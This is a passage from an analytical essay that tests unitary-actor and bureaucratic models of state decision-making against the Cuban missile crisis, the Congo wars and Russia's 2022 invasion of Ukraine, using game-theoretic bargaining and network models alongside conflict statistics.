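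Khrushchev had other reasons for alarm that weekend, including a letter in which Castro urged him to launch a nuclear attack if the Americans invaded. The Jupiters may have mattered less to him than they seem to. According to Fursenko and Naftali, he had already told his colleagues on 28 October that they must retreat when Dobrynin's report of the American offer reached them. Since the 25th, he had also been considering a withdrawal in exchange for a promise not to invade Cuba.

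### Three models or twelve?

In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) criticise the logic of Allison's models without addressing the history. They sort models of policymaking by four assumptions: whether there is one decision-maker or several, whether multiple decision-makers share goals, whether decision-makers are perfectly rational, and whether they have complete information. These assumptions can be combined in twelve ways.

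Allison's Model I is the simplest of the twelve, with one perfectly rational decision-maker who has complete information. Bendor and Hammond object that governments are constantly uncertain about one another's capabilities and motives. Neither ExCom's debate about the two letters nor the calculation above would make sense without uncertainty. Some of Model II's supposed successes therefore come only from comparing it with a weak version of Model I. For example, a rational president with a bad estimate of an air strike may also reject it, as Model II predicts.

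Bendor and Hammond also find it hard to tell Models II and III apart. In both, several people with limited understanding and conflicting goals influence what the government does. Allison uses the quarrel over the U-2 flights to illustrate organisational routine, for example, but it was plainly also a bargaining contest. Many of his hypotheses follow only loosely from his assumptions, and Bendor and Hammond argue that several key claims of Model II are logically mistaken.

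It is doubtful that rigid routines make a government rigid. Krasner notes that a president can break up programmes and recombine the parts. If a president can switch each of ten routines on or off independently, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible policies.

The typology also includes a case missing from Allison's models, in which many actors share goals but have different information. This seems to fit 27 October best. Nothing suggests that Grechko, Maultsby or Savitsky wanted a war that their leaders did not. They lacked information, or had information that their leaders lacked. The Americans had sent Moscow a description of the signals they would use to order submarines to surface, but the Soviet captains later said they never received it. Better communication might have prevented this kind of danger, but it would do little to settle a dispute between services that want different things.

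The 1999 edition of *Essence of Decision* uses the recordings and renames Model II "organizational behavior". Bernstein argues in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the new edition still fails to explain the crisis and leaves some of the first edition's conceptual problems unsolved.

### Did anyone see it coming?

Events before the crisis provide a fairer test, because analysts had to judge without knowing the outcome. On 19 September the American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded, for two reasons, that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. They thought the risk would be too great for Soviet leaders, which is a Model I argument. They also thought it unlikely because Soviet leaders had not been known to station such missiles abroad, which follows the Model II rule of thumb that tomorrow will be like today.

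Two people were right about the missiles, for different reasons. McCone reasoned from purpose. He could see no good explanation for the military equipment arriving in Cuba except that missiles would follow. By late September, Colonel John Wright of the Defense Intelligence Agency also suspected missiles near San Cristóbal, in western Cuba, because the anti-aircraft sites there formed a pattern that Soviet forces used to protect missile bases at home. This was a success for Model II, and more precise than McCone's because it gave the Americans a place to look. Model II was good for predicting how Soviet forces would build a base, but not whether Khrushchev would order one.

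Allison's forecasts have a mixed record. He thought an agreement to stop deploying defences against ballistic missiles was much less likely than Model I analysts believed, because it would practically dismantle the Soviet organisation that ran them. The United States and the Soviet Union did sign a treaty in 1972, but it limited the defences without banning them and let the Soviet Union keep its system around Moscow. The outcome fits a suggestion he derived from Model III, that agreements are easier to reach when they do not cut deeply into the power of important officials.

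In August 1968 Allison also asked when North Vietnam would surrender. Under Model I, it would give up once the costs of fighting exceeded the benefits, and American bombing could hasten this. Models II and III suggested that surrender would come later, after the leaders changed or power shifted among them. All three forecasts wrongly assumed that North Vietnam would be the side to give up. Its leader, Ho Chi Minh, died in 1969, but his successors kept fighting and won in 1975.

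Model II is also less useful for explaining sudden changes of direction. Krasner's example is President Richard Nixon's visit to China in 1972, after more than twenty years of American hostility to its communist government. Model II can explain why a policy is slow or clumsy when officials resist it, but an analyst still has to look at the president to explain why the policy changed.

### Groups are about as biased as individuals

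Even if a president or a small committee makes the decision, it isn't obvious that one can treat the group as a single mind. People might correct each other's mistakes when they talk. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested this in three large experiments. They examined biases that psychologists have found in individuals and that may make leaders more willing to fight:

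- Reactive devaluation, which means thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it.
- The intentionality bias, which is a tendency to assume that others meant the harm they caused.
- Risk-seeking when facing losses, which leads people to gamble on avoiding a loss altogether when they could accept a smaller, certain one.

Some groups in the experiments had a hierarchy and others decided as equals. Neither arrangement significantly reduced the biases, and groups were just as susceptible to them as individuals were. Diverse groups were about as biased as more uniform ones, but slightly more prone to disagreement.

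A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose each adviser judges how hostile an enemy's action was, and that adviser i's judgement is the true value t plus a bias b that everyone shares and a random personal error e_i. The average judgement of n advisers is:

t + b + (e₁ + … + e_n)/n

If the personal errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10, averaging 14 judgements reduces the random part to 10/√14, or about 2.7. Discussion can help with these differing errors, but it doesn't reduce the shared bias. If b is 5, the group will overestimate the enemy's hostility by 5 on average, like each of its members.

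The result answers a common objection to psychological explanations of foreign policy, that findings about individuals may not apply to the groups that make decisions. When ExCom's members treated the shooting down of Anderson's plane as Moscow's choice, they seem to have made the kind of error that one person would have made alone. An analyst who models such a group as one biased decision-maker will lose little accuracy in this respect.

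The experiments are about bias, though, and two equally biased groups can still want different things. A group can also be as biased as its average member but have no consistent ranking of outcomes, like the cabinet with three factions. So the findings support treating ExCom as one mind when explaining how it interpreted Soviet behaviour, but they do not show that its members agreed on what to do.

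The findings also cannot be extended to officers in the field, because the experiments studied people who decided together. The officers around Grechko could not reach even their own commander, and Savitsky had to guess from the explosions around his submarine whether a war had started. He would still have had to guess if the discussions in Washington and Moscow had been free of bias.

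## The Congo wars: conflict among dozens of armed groups

On 27 October 1962 a few officers acted without orders, but they belonged to armies that otherwise obeyed Kennedy and Khrushchev. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, many fighters since the 1990s have belonged to no country's army. The war of 1998–2003 involved several foreign armies, the rebel movements they backed and many local militias. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated that the war and its aftermath had caused 5.4 million deaths by 2007, mostly from disease and hunger. Other researchers think this figure is much too high.

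The war grew out of the genocide in neighbouring Rwanda (König, Rohner and colleagues, 2017, *Networks in Conflict*). In 1994 Hutu extremists there killed nearly a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. A Tutsi-led rebel army then took power, and over a million Hutus, including many of the killers, fled to Congo. In 1996 Rwanda and Uganda backed a Congolese rebellion under Laurent-Désiré Kabila, who overthrew the dictator Mobutu Sese Seko the next year.

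Kabila soon resented his sponsors. In 1998 he dismissed his Rwandan chief of staff, James Kabarebe, and ordered Rwandan and Ugandan troops to leave. Rwanda and Uganda responded by arming a new rebel movement, the Rally for Congolese Democracy (RCD), which took control of the east. Kabila had the support of Angola, Zimbabwe, Namibia, Chad and Sudan, as well as local militias known as Mayi-Mayi and the exiled Hutu fighters of the Democratic Forces for the Liberation of Rwanda (FDLR).

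The invading Rwandan and Ugandan troops then fought each other around the Congolese city of Kisangani in 1999 and 2000, killing more than 600 civilians. The RCD split into a Rwandan-backed faction and a Ugandan-backed one. An assassin killed Kabila in 2001, and his son Joseph succeeded him. In a 2002 peace agreement, Joseph Kabila promised to stop supporting anti-Rwandan rebels. The war officially ended in July 2003, but fighting continued in the east.

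### What the neighbouring governments wanted

Rwanda's conduct fits the unitary-actor model fairly well. Its new leaders had an enemy army camped across the border. They wanted a Congolese government that would disarm these fighters or, failing that, friendly rebels in control of the border region. These goals explain why Rwanda helped to install Kabila and turned on him when he expelled its troops. They also explain why, in August 1998, Kabarebe flew soldiers across Congo to an air base near the Atlantic coast to march on the capital. A government might do this to replace Kabila, but not just to guard its border.

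Angola's government stopped the march. It was fighting a civil war against the UNITA rebels, who had used Congo as a base, and did not want a new government in Kinshasa that might help them. Rebels fighting Uganda's government also operated from Congolese territory.

The battles in Kisangani are harder to explain this way. Rwanda and Uganda both wanted Kabila gone and hostile rebels away from their borders, and neither goal required them to fight each other over a city hundreds of kilometres inside Congo. But Kisangani was a centre of the diamond trade, and United Nations investigators later reported that officers of both armies were making money from Congolese minerals. An analyst could add minerals to each state's goals, but security and money together could explain sending troops almost anywhere. It is also unclear whether the money was a goal of the state or of the officers who earned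 it.

National aims explain who armed the largest rebel groups, but little of the fighting was between national armies. In the data that König and colleagues use for 1998 to 2010, clashes between the Congolese and Rwandan armies make up only about 1 per cent of the violence. This measure counts a skirmish and a major battle equally, so it understates what a regular army could do in a few days.

### Disputes over land and local power

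People often use a national war to pursue quarrels of their own. Kalyvas (2003), in *The Ontology of "Political Violence"*, argues that violence in such wars often has more to do with local and private conflicts than with the "master" cleavage, the division the war is supposed to be about. For example, a man who wants his neighbour's field can denounce him to soldiers as a rebel. The soldiers gain an informer, and if they kill the neighbour, the man can take the field. The death then looks like part of the war between the government and the rebels. Kalyvas calls such arrangements alliances, in which local people and national organisations act together for different reasons.

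In the north-eastern province of Ituri, Hema herders and Lendu farmers had fought over land long before foreign troops came. During the war both communities had militias that looked for sponsors. The main Hema militia, the Union of Congolese Patriots, seized the provincial capital with Ugandan help in 2002. Within months it had turned to Rwanda, and Ugandan troops drove it out of the capital. A foreign diplomat could have seen the militia as a Ugandan proxy one year and a Rwandan proxy the next, though its local enemies stayed the same.

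The political scientist Séverine Autesserre argued in her book *The Trouble with the Congo* (2010) that peacemakers had overlooked local conflicts. According to UMBC's summary of the book, she spent a year and a half in the field and did more than 330 interviews. She found that rivalries over land, resources and local power motivated much of the violence during the transition of 2003–2006. Diplomats and peacekeepers shared assumptions about their work that ruled out dealing with these rivalries, so they concentrated on governments and national leaders.

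Jason Stearns, a researcher on Congo, argued in the Congo Research Group's *So how do we help the eastern Congo?* that the main armed groups since 2003 had not come from village disputes. His example is the National Congress for the Defence of the People (CNDP). When the Rwandan-backed faction of the RCD joined the transitional government in 2003, its leaders expected to do badly in the coming elections. Many rich people in the eastern city of Goma had prospered under its protection. Senior RCD officers therefore formed the CNDP, in coordination with officials in Goma and in Kigali, the Rwandan capital. More than twenty other groups formed in response. Many had links to politicians, and some hoped to benefit from programmes that paid fighters to disarm.

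Stearns also doubts that local mediation can stop groups of this kind. A commander called Tsheka had close ties to Congolese army officers, and most community leaders in his area had already disowned him, so he had little reason to listen to them. Donors had also tried some of what Autesserre recommended. UN-Habitat, a United Nations agency, had received over $8 million for committees to settle land disputes.

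In *Guest Post*, Autesserre (2012) replied that Stearns had oversimplified her argument. In her book, she recommends local peacemaking in addition to diplomacy between leaders, and says that local work alone would produce only a fragile peace. She pointed out that only a few international organisations were doing such work in the Kivus, the two eastern provinces on the Rwandan border. In *A commentary on Séverine Autesserre's The trouble with the Congo*, Mampilly (2011) found her account of the peacemakers' culture convincing, but thought that local factors could not fully explain how much suspicion remained.

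Stearns seems to be right about the groups that did most of the fighting. Leaving out the Congolese army, fifteen groups account for 82 per cent of the clashes in König and colleagues' data. But these data exclude attacks on civilians and probably miss many small clashes, where one would expect village disputes to show up. Stearns himself says that some Mayi-Mayi groups have strong rural roots, and that many groups that began with local grievances later developed interests of their own. Such a militia would no longer need the original land dispute as a reason to fight, so settling the dispute might not stop the fighting.

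### Eighty groups and one prize

Some Mayi-Mayi militias in Congo supported the government but fought each other, and units of the Congolese army mutinied. Because alliances did not divide the fighters into two camps, König and colleagues model the war as a network of 80 groups, in which any two may be allies, enemies or neutral. The average group had 2.4 allies and nearly 3 enemies.

The groups compete for a fixed prize, such as territory and minerals. Each chooses how much effort to put into fighting, and its strength also depends on the efforts of others:

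φᵢ = xᵢ + β · (sum of its allies' efforts) − γ · (sum of its enemies' efforts)

Here xᵢ is group i's own effort and φᵢ is its strength. The coefficients β and γ measure how much its allies help and its enemies hurt. If the prize is worth 1 and Φ is the total strength of all groups, group i's payoff is:

φᵢ / Φ − xᵢ

A group whose strength falls below zero drops out and suffers a penalty for being defeated. Allies want to weaken their common enemies but still compete with each other for the prize, so each would like the others to do more of the fighting.

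A simple case shows how friendships and enmities change the total amount of fighting. Suppose there are n identical groups, each with a allies and e enemies. One more unit of effort adds 1 to a group's own strength, adds β to each ally's and takes γ from each enemy's. Total strength therefore rises by s = 1 + βa − γe. A group gains nothing by changing its effort when the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost:

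(Φ − s · φᵢ) / Φ² = 1

Because the groups are identical, φᵢ = Φ/n, which gives Φ = 1 − s/n. Total strength is also s times total effort, so total effort is:

1/s − 1/n

With ten groups and no links between them, s is 1 and total effort is 0.90, or 90 per cent of the prize's value. Using König and colleagues' estimates of 0.114 for β and 0.083 for γ, three allies each would reduce total effort to 0.65. Three enemies each would increase it to 1.23. The groups would then spend more on the war than the prize is worth, although none of them wants the prize more than before, and they would keep fighting because defeat would be worse.

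This model replaces the unitary state with eighty unitary groups, each with one payoff and one decision. That is more realistic for a militia under one commander than for Congo as a whole, but still questionable. The RCD split in two, and many units of the Congolese army were former militias whose members had stayed together. If the army is several factions, treating it as one group repeats the original problem on a smaller scale.

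### Using rain to identify causes

To estimate β and γ, one has to know how a group responds when its allies or enemies fight more. Comparing their numbers of clashes is misleading. If two enemies both fight more in the same year, either may have provoked the other, or a rise in mineral prices may have given both a reason to fight.

König and colleagues use rainfall to get around this problem. Good rain improves harvests, so fewer men are willing to leave their farms to join a militia, and mud makes it harder to move troops. Rain in an enemy's territory therefore reduces that enemy's fighting for reasons unrelated to the group under study. If that group then also fights less, the enemy's reduced fighting is probably the cause. Nearby groups often get the same weather, so the researchers also control for rain in the group's own territory.

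The data include 4,676 violent events. For every ten additional clashes involving a group's enemies, the group took part in about 0.8 more, and for every ten involving its allies, about 1.1 fewer. Fighting by neutral groups had no detectable effect. The total effects were large because some groups had many active enemies. An increase of one standard deviation in enemies' fighting (110 clashes) led to about nine more clashes for a group, while the average group took part in only six a year.

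The method fails if rain in one place affects distant groups in other ways, such as by changing food prices or driving people from their homes. König and colleagues argue that both effects were small, since poor roads and insecurity had left little trade between regions and nearly all displaced people were fleeing violence. A clash between two enemies also counts towards both groups' totals, so a fall in one group's fighting can automatically lower the other's, which might inflate the estimate for enemies. This double counting can't explain the negative estimate for allies, because joint operations also count for both groups and would push that estimate up. When König and colleagues used satellite measurements of rainfall instead of rain gauges, the results pointed the same way but were less stable.

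### Which groups, and which quarrels, mattered most

König and colleagues use these estimates to simulate how much fighting would remain if a group left the war. The table compares each group's share of the fighting with the predicted fall in total fighting if that group left.

| Group | Share of fighting | Fall in total fighting without it |
|---|---|---|
| RCD-Goma, backed by Rwanda | 8.7% | 15.1% |
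| FDLR, Hutu fighters from Rwanda | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| RCD-Kisangani, backed by Uganda | 6.0% | 9.4% |
| Mayi-Mayi | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| Rwandan army | 5.3% | 6.6% |
| Ugandan army | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Lord's Resistance Army, from Uganda | 4.1% | 5.6% |

RCD-Goma had fourteen enemies and only four allies, so many other groups would have one less reason to fight if it left. The FDLR had more allies than enemies. Without it, its allies would have to do more of their own fighting, which would cancel part of the benefit of removing it.

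König and colleagues estimate that removing all 29 foreign groups would reduce the fighting by 27 per cent if the remaining groups kept the same allies and enemies. If alliances can change, the estimated reduction rises to 41 per cent. But for the removal of Rwanda, Uganda and their associates, allowing alliances to change lowers the estimate from 46 to 33 per cent. Any intervention big enough to end much of the fighting would probably also change the alliances, so its effects are hard to predict.

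In the simulations, arms embargoes do little to reduce violence. Even if an embargo made fighting ten times as expensive for one group, total violence would fall by at most 3 per cent, because other groups would fight more. Reconciliation works better, and fighting would fall by 65 per cent if all enemies in the network became neutral towards each other. Peace between the Congolese and Rwandan armies alone would reduce it by about 6 per cent, six times their direct share of the violence, because each would also have less reason to fight elsewhere.

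That is a large reduction for a single agreement, but about 94 per cent of the fighting would remain. But the simulation covers only the hostility between the two armies. The effect would have been much larger if Rwanda had also given up its main proxy, RCD-Goma. Removing both the Rwandan army and RCD-Goma reduces the predicted fighting by 24 per cent. König and colleagues acknowledge that the figures are rough, and the data come from a period that ended in 2010.

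### More parties, fewer acceptable deals

In *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006), the political scientist David Cunningham used monthly data on civil wars since the Second World War and found that wars with more veto players lasted longer. A veto player is a party that can keep the war going on its own if it dislikes a settlement.

He gives several reasons. Each additional party has its own demands, so fewer settlements satisfy everyone. Each also has its own private estimate of how well it would do by fighting on. Alliances may shift during the talks, and a party that signs last can hold out for a better offer.

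Adding parties to a conflict can rule out a settlement even if none is more optimistic than before, because their overestimates add up. Suppose the parties are dividing something worth 100, and continuing the war would destroy 12 of it. If everyone correctly predicted the result of the war, the amounts they expected to win would total 88. Now suppose each party overestimates its own winnings by 5. Two parties will together demand at least 98, so they can still agree. Three will demand at least 103, which is more than there is to divide.

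Most of Congo's militias are too weak to keep a national war going, so they are not veto players in this sense. They can still spoil peace locally, and settlements may encourage new ones to form. A government that offers money or army posts to groups that disarm gives ambitious men a reason to start one. Stearns suggests some did so in response to the CNDP.

### M23 and the Washington agreement

In 2012 former CNDP fighters left the Congolese army and formed the March 23 Movement, or M23. They captured Goma that year but soon lost it. The group took up arms again in late 2021 and captured Goma and Bukavu, the capitals of the two Kivu provinces, in early 2025. United Nations experts have found evidence that Rwanda supports M23. Rwanda denies this and says it is defending itself against Hutu militias in Congo.

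On 4 December 2025 the Congolese president, Félix Tshisekedi, and the Rwandan president, Paul Kagame, signed a peace agreement in Washington. In the main exchange, as summarised in Africanews' *DR Congo–Rwanda* (2026), Congo would neutralise the FDLR and Rwanda would withdraw its forces. M23 was not a party to this agreement, but had accepted a ceasefire in separate Qatar-led talks with the Congolese government. Within days of the signing, M23 captured the city of Uvira. It reportedly withdrew in mid-January 2026, according to IPIS, a Belgian research institute.

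In August 2026 the Congolese government and M23 agreed on a roadmap for further talks in Switzerland, with a mechanism to monitor ceasefire violations. allAfrica's *DR Congo and M23 Rebels Agree on Peace Roadmap* (2026) lists sanctions, detainees and political reforms as unresolved. By early December M23 had taken the town of Luvungi and was advancing on Uvira again, and at least 6,000 people had fled to Burundi. The Los Angeles Times' *Congo's rebel violence rages on* (2026) reports that more than 100 armed groups operate in eastern Congo.

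A deal between governments can bind an armed group that depends on one of them. In January 2009, after reaching an understanding with Joseph Kabila, Rwanda arrested the CNDP's leader, Laurent Nkunda. Two months later, the CNDP agreed to join the Congolese army. Rwanda's cooperation made the agreement possible, and it held for about three years. The founders of M23, which is named after the agreement's date, 23 March, then accused the government of breaking it.

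The failure since 2025 may therefore have less to do with the number of armed groups than with what Rwanda's government wants. Onesphore Sematumba of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, told the Associated Press that the Americans had imposed the text on governments that "weren't truly convinced". The agreement also requires both states to end all support for armed groups, which is hard to enforce against Rwanda because it says it gives none. The separate economic deal that the agreement required did go ahead. It gave American companies access to Congolese minerals, and the two governments that made it did not need the FDLR's consent.

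Congo's promise is different because its government may be unable to keep it. The FDLR has survived for decades, including a joint Congolese–Rwandan offensive in 2009. Suppose that Kigali thinks there is an even chance that Congo is sincerely trying to suppress the group. If Congo is sincere, there is a 70 per cent chance that the FDLR will still carry out an attack in the coming year, and if it isn't, the chance is 90 per cent. After an attack, the probability that Congo was sincere is:

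(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.44

The attack should hardly change the Rwandan government's opinion of Congo's intentions. But a Rwandan leader who assumes that the Congolese government controls everyone on its territory will see the attack as a broken promise, and one who wants to keep troops in Congo will have an excuse.

M23 also has Congolese allies whose goals differ from Rwanda's. It now belongs to a coalition under Joseph Kabila, who was president when M23 first rebelled. If Kagame withdrew his soldiers, M23 would be much weaker, but Kabila would still have his quarrel with Tshisekedi, and the smaller militias would still have their own reasons to fight.

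### How many of today's conflicts are between states?

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) recorded 65 conflicts in 2025 that involved at least one government. Eight of these were between states, the most since UCDP's records began in 1946, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* (2026). The other 57 were within states. UCDP also recorded 75 conflicts in which no government took part, such as fighting between drug cartels, as Rustad (2026) reports in *Conflict Trends*. Conflicts between states made up 12 per cent of those involving a government and 6 per cent of all conflicts.

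| Type of violence in 2025 | Conflicts | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Between states | 8 | about 153,000, together with conflicts within states |
| Within states | 57 | included above |
| Between non-state groups | 75 | about 14,500 |
| Attacks on civilians | not counted as conflicts | about 76,500 |

The war between Russia and Ukraine alone killed at least 94,700 people, about 39 per cent of the 244,600 who died in all organised violence that year. An analyst who studied only wars between states would miss nearly all of the world's conflicts but cover more than three fifths of the battle deaths in conflicts involving a government.

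The unitary-actor model can still be useful in a civil war. If a government with firm control of its army faces one disciplined rebel movement, an analyst can treat them much like two states. This is harder when several conflicts overlap. Rustad reports that only 16 of the 35 countries with a conflict involving a government had just one, while Myanmar had five civil conflicts and Nigeria had fourteen between non-state groups alone.

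The Uppsala Conflict Data Program treats a foreign army that helps a rebel group as taking part in a conflict within a state. Its statistics therefore count M23's war in Congo as a civil war, although the goals of Rwanda's government explain a good deal of it. Uppsala University gives four pairs of states as examples of conflicts between states, and Congo and Rwanda are not among them.

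## Russia's invasion of Ukraine: the state's aims and the ruler's

On 24 February 2022 Russia, under President Vladimir Putin, invaded Ukraine from the north, east and south. It had seized Crimea in 2014 and had since backed separatists in the Donbas, the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk. Russian troops failed to take Kyiv and left the north after about six weeks, but the war in the east and south was still going on in December 2026. Most of the fighting is between the regular armies of two governments, so the unitary-actor model is more likely to fit here than in Congo.

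### Why two states should find a deal

War inflicts losses on both sides, so both would do much better to agree beforehand on the terms it would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats their failure to do so as the central puzzle about war. A government's expectation of gaining more than it lost doesn't solve the puzzle, because it would have gained even more by getting the same terms without a fight. Anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, explains why nothing stops a state from attacking, but not why it would choose such a destructive way of getting what it wants.

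Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory, and let x be A's share of it. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs them c_A and c_B, measured in the same units as the prize. The expected value of war is then:

for A: p − c_A

for B: 1 − p − c_B

A prefers a deal to war if x is greater than p − c_A. B keeps 1 − x, so it prefers the deal if x is less than p + c_B. The bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to war, is therefore:

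p − c_A < x < p + c_B

The range of deals that both sides prefer to war has width c_A + c_B, so such a deal exists as long as war costs something. For example, if attacker A has a 0.6 chance of winning, and war costs A 0.10 and the defender 0.15, then war is worth 0.50 to A and 0.25 to the defender. Any deal that gives A between 0.50 and 0.75 is better for both. These numbers and the variations on them below are illustrative, and nobody has measured such values for Russia or Ukraine.

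Fearon's result requires that there is a true probability of victory, that neither government enjoys gambling with the prize, and that they can divide it. He considers these assumptions weak, though he allows that Hitler may have been the kind of gambler the model excludes.

### Why the deal may fail

The two governments may disagree about who would win. If the attacker thinks its chance is 0.9, it demands at least 0.80, but a defender who puts the attacker's chance at 0.6 will concede no more than 0.75. The bargaining range disappears whenever their estimates differ by more than the combined cost of war, here 0.25. They could in principle compare what they know, but both have a motive to bluff. A defender who would give in has as much reason to promise to fight to the end as one who means it, so the attacker learns little from the promise. The defender could prove its resolve by revealing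 its defence plans, but this might help the attacker defeat them.

Governments that agree about the odds of winning can still face a commitment problem if those odds are about to change. Suppose the attacker's chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.3 once the defender has rearmed. After that, the defender will concede at most 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45, but the attacker can get 0.50 by fighting now. The defender would promise to keep conceding more, but nothing would make it keep that promise after it rearmed. It could offer a bigger share until then, but if the years before rearmament account for less than about 9 per cent of the prize's total value, even the whole prize for those years would not be enough.

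Fearon's last possibility is an indivisible stake. If one side must get everything, both sides prefer war (worth 0.50 to the attacker and 0.25 to the defender) to getting nothing. Fearon finds this less convincing, because governments can usually add money or concessions on other issues. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over who should be king of Spain. In theory the rival candidates could have taken turns, but no court in Europe would have accepted that. A coin toss could also give each side a chance at a stake they cannot split, but the loser would have to honour the result, which is again a commitment problem.

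These conditions make war possible but not certain. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If observers could tell from the facts that a crisis would lead to war, the two governments could too, and they would adjust their offers.

### A ruler with a private stake in war

Fearon admits in a footnote that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would have been a more accurate name for his subject. He thinks wars in which leaders get the benefits and the population bears the burdens are very important in practice, but he sets them aside.

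*Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) defines a leader's political bias as the share of a war's gains that goes to him, divided by his share of what the country puts at risk. An unbiased leader has a ratio of 1 and sees the war as the whole country would. If both leaders are unbiased and can make a binding deal, some payment will always prevent war, but if the biases are large enough, no payment will.

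Suppose the attacker's ruler bears only 0.02 of the cost of 0.10, and that fighting the war brings him a private gain of 0.20 in popularity or power. He then demands at least:

0.6 − 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.78

The defender still concedes no more than 0.75, so no deal is possible, even though each country as a whole would prefer any split between 0.50 and 0.75 to war.

A ruler who didn't care about his soldiers' deaths, but gained nothing privately from the war, would still settle for anything above 0.58. To rule out every deal, he has to gain more from the war itself than his own cost plus the defender's, which together come to 0.17. He also has no need of a war if he would be just as popular after winning without one. Putin's approval rose above 80 per cent in 2014 after he took Crimea almost without fighting.

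A moderately biased ruler can even get his country a better settlement. If the private gain were 0.10, he would demand at least 0.68, which the defender would still accept, while an unbiased leader might have settled for 0.51. Jackson and Morelli find that when such payments are possible, at least one of two countries will choose a biased leader for this reason. But citizens who misjudge the other side's strength may choose a leader who is too biased to settle.

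In one version of their model, a country's chance of winning equals its share of the two countries' combined wealth. A leader with bias B then wants to attack, if no payment is on offer, when:

(B − 1) · G · w / (w + W) > C

In this formula, w is the target's wealth and W the attacker's, C is the fraction of its wealth that each country loses by fighting, and G is the fraction of the loser's wealth that the winner takes. In 2021 Russia's economy was about nine times the size of Ukraine's, so w / (w + W) was about 0.1. If war destroys 5 per cent of a country's wealth and victory brings half of the loser's, B must be greater than 2, so an unbiased leader would never attack under these assumptions. Russia had much more to lose than to take, so anyone who explains the invasion by material gain has to identify who stood to gain.

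*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, explains where such biases come from with selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support he needs to stay in office. A ruler with a billion dollars to spend can give a thousand backers a million each, but if he needs ten million voters, he can give each only a hundred, so he does better to spend the money on things that benefit everyone, such as security. A leader with a large coalition depends on successful policies and is likely to lose his job if he loses a war, while one with a small coalition can survive a bad war as long as he keeps paying his backers. If the selectorate is large, those backers also know that he can easily replace them. Putin's survival in office after almost five years of war fits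 the theory, but the theory does not explain why he invaded in 2022 and not earlier, since his coalition had been small for many years.

### What the models make of February 2022

Ukraine's growing ties to the West suggest a commitment problem. NATO declared in 2008 that Ukraine would one day become a member. After 2014, NATO countries trained its soldiers and sold it anti-tank missiles and drones. If Russian leaders expected their chance of winning to keep falling, they had a reason to fight soon. Ukraine could not easily reassure them, because it could reverse a promise of neutrality. It had adopted non-aligned status in 2010 and abandoned it in 2014, though only after Russia had taken Crimea.

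A commitment problem rules out every deal only if the expected shift in power is large compared with the losses from war, and Russia probably did not face such a shift. NATO had set no date for Ukraine's membership, and several members opposed it. When Finland, which has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, applied to join NATO in 2022, Putin said that its membership posed no direct threat. Reuters reported in September 2022, citing three people close to the Russian leadership, that Putin's envoy Dmitry Kozak had negotiated a provisional deal to keep Ukraine out of NATO as the war began, and that Putin had rejected it. The Kremlin denied this. If the report is true, either Putin did not trust the deal to hold or he wanted something other than Ukrainian neutrality.

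Another explanation is that Putin misjudged Ukraine's resistance. His army planned for a short campaign, and American intelligence also expected Russia to take Kyiv within days. In Fearon's model, such a mistake can explain a war only if the two governments' expectations differed. If Ukrainian leaders had also expected to lose in a week, they should have accepted harsh terms. President Volodymyr Zelensky's government could judge better than anyone in Moscow how hard Ukrainians would fight, but it would have promised fierce resistance whatever it expected, so Putin had little reason to believe it.

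The misjudgement may also have come from inside the Russian state. Gluck (2023), in *What Makes a State Rational?*, quotes the British minister James Cleverly, who said that people did not tell Putin what he needed to hear and that he did not listen when they did. Fearon counts a leader's habit of surrounding himself with yes-men as irrational. But an intelligence officer who sends the president cheerful reports to keep his job is acting rationally on an aim of his own. If this happened, the Russian state had better information than its ruler, and a model that gives the state a single set of beliefs cannot represent that difference.

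The last explanation is about Putin himself. In July 2021 he published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were "one people". Someone who believes this may want Ukraine badly, but in Fearon's model that is not enough to cause a war. Costs in the model are relative to the value of the prize, so a stronger desire makes c_A smaller, but the defender's costs still leave room for a deal. War becomes more likely when the defender cares as much about keeping its independence, because its relative costs are then small too. If both costs shrink to 0.01, the bargaining range runs only from 0.59 to 0.61, and a disagreement of three percentage points about the odds of victory is enough to close it. Putin's beliefs and the poor intelligence he received are therefore a more convincing explanation together than either is alone.

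There is less evidence that Putin invaded to stay in office. His main opponent, Alexei Navalny, was in prison, and the next presidential election was two years away. The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, measured his approval at 71 per cent in February 2022 and 83 per cent in March. This rise could be the private gain in the example above, but Russians had good reason to be careful with pollsters that month, and Putin may not have invaded to raise his approval. Some of his critics suggest he feared that a successful democracy in Ukraine would set an example for Russians, which would connect his hold on office with Ukraine's ties to the West.

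### Was the invasion rational state policy?

The American political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato defend the unitary account in their book *How States Think*. An extract published in UnHerd, *The Russian invasion was a rational act* (2023), contains their main argument. They argue that a decision can be rational even if it fails or is murderously unjust. They consider a state rational if its leaders rely on a credible theory of world politics and decide through deliberation.

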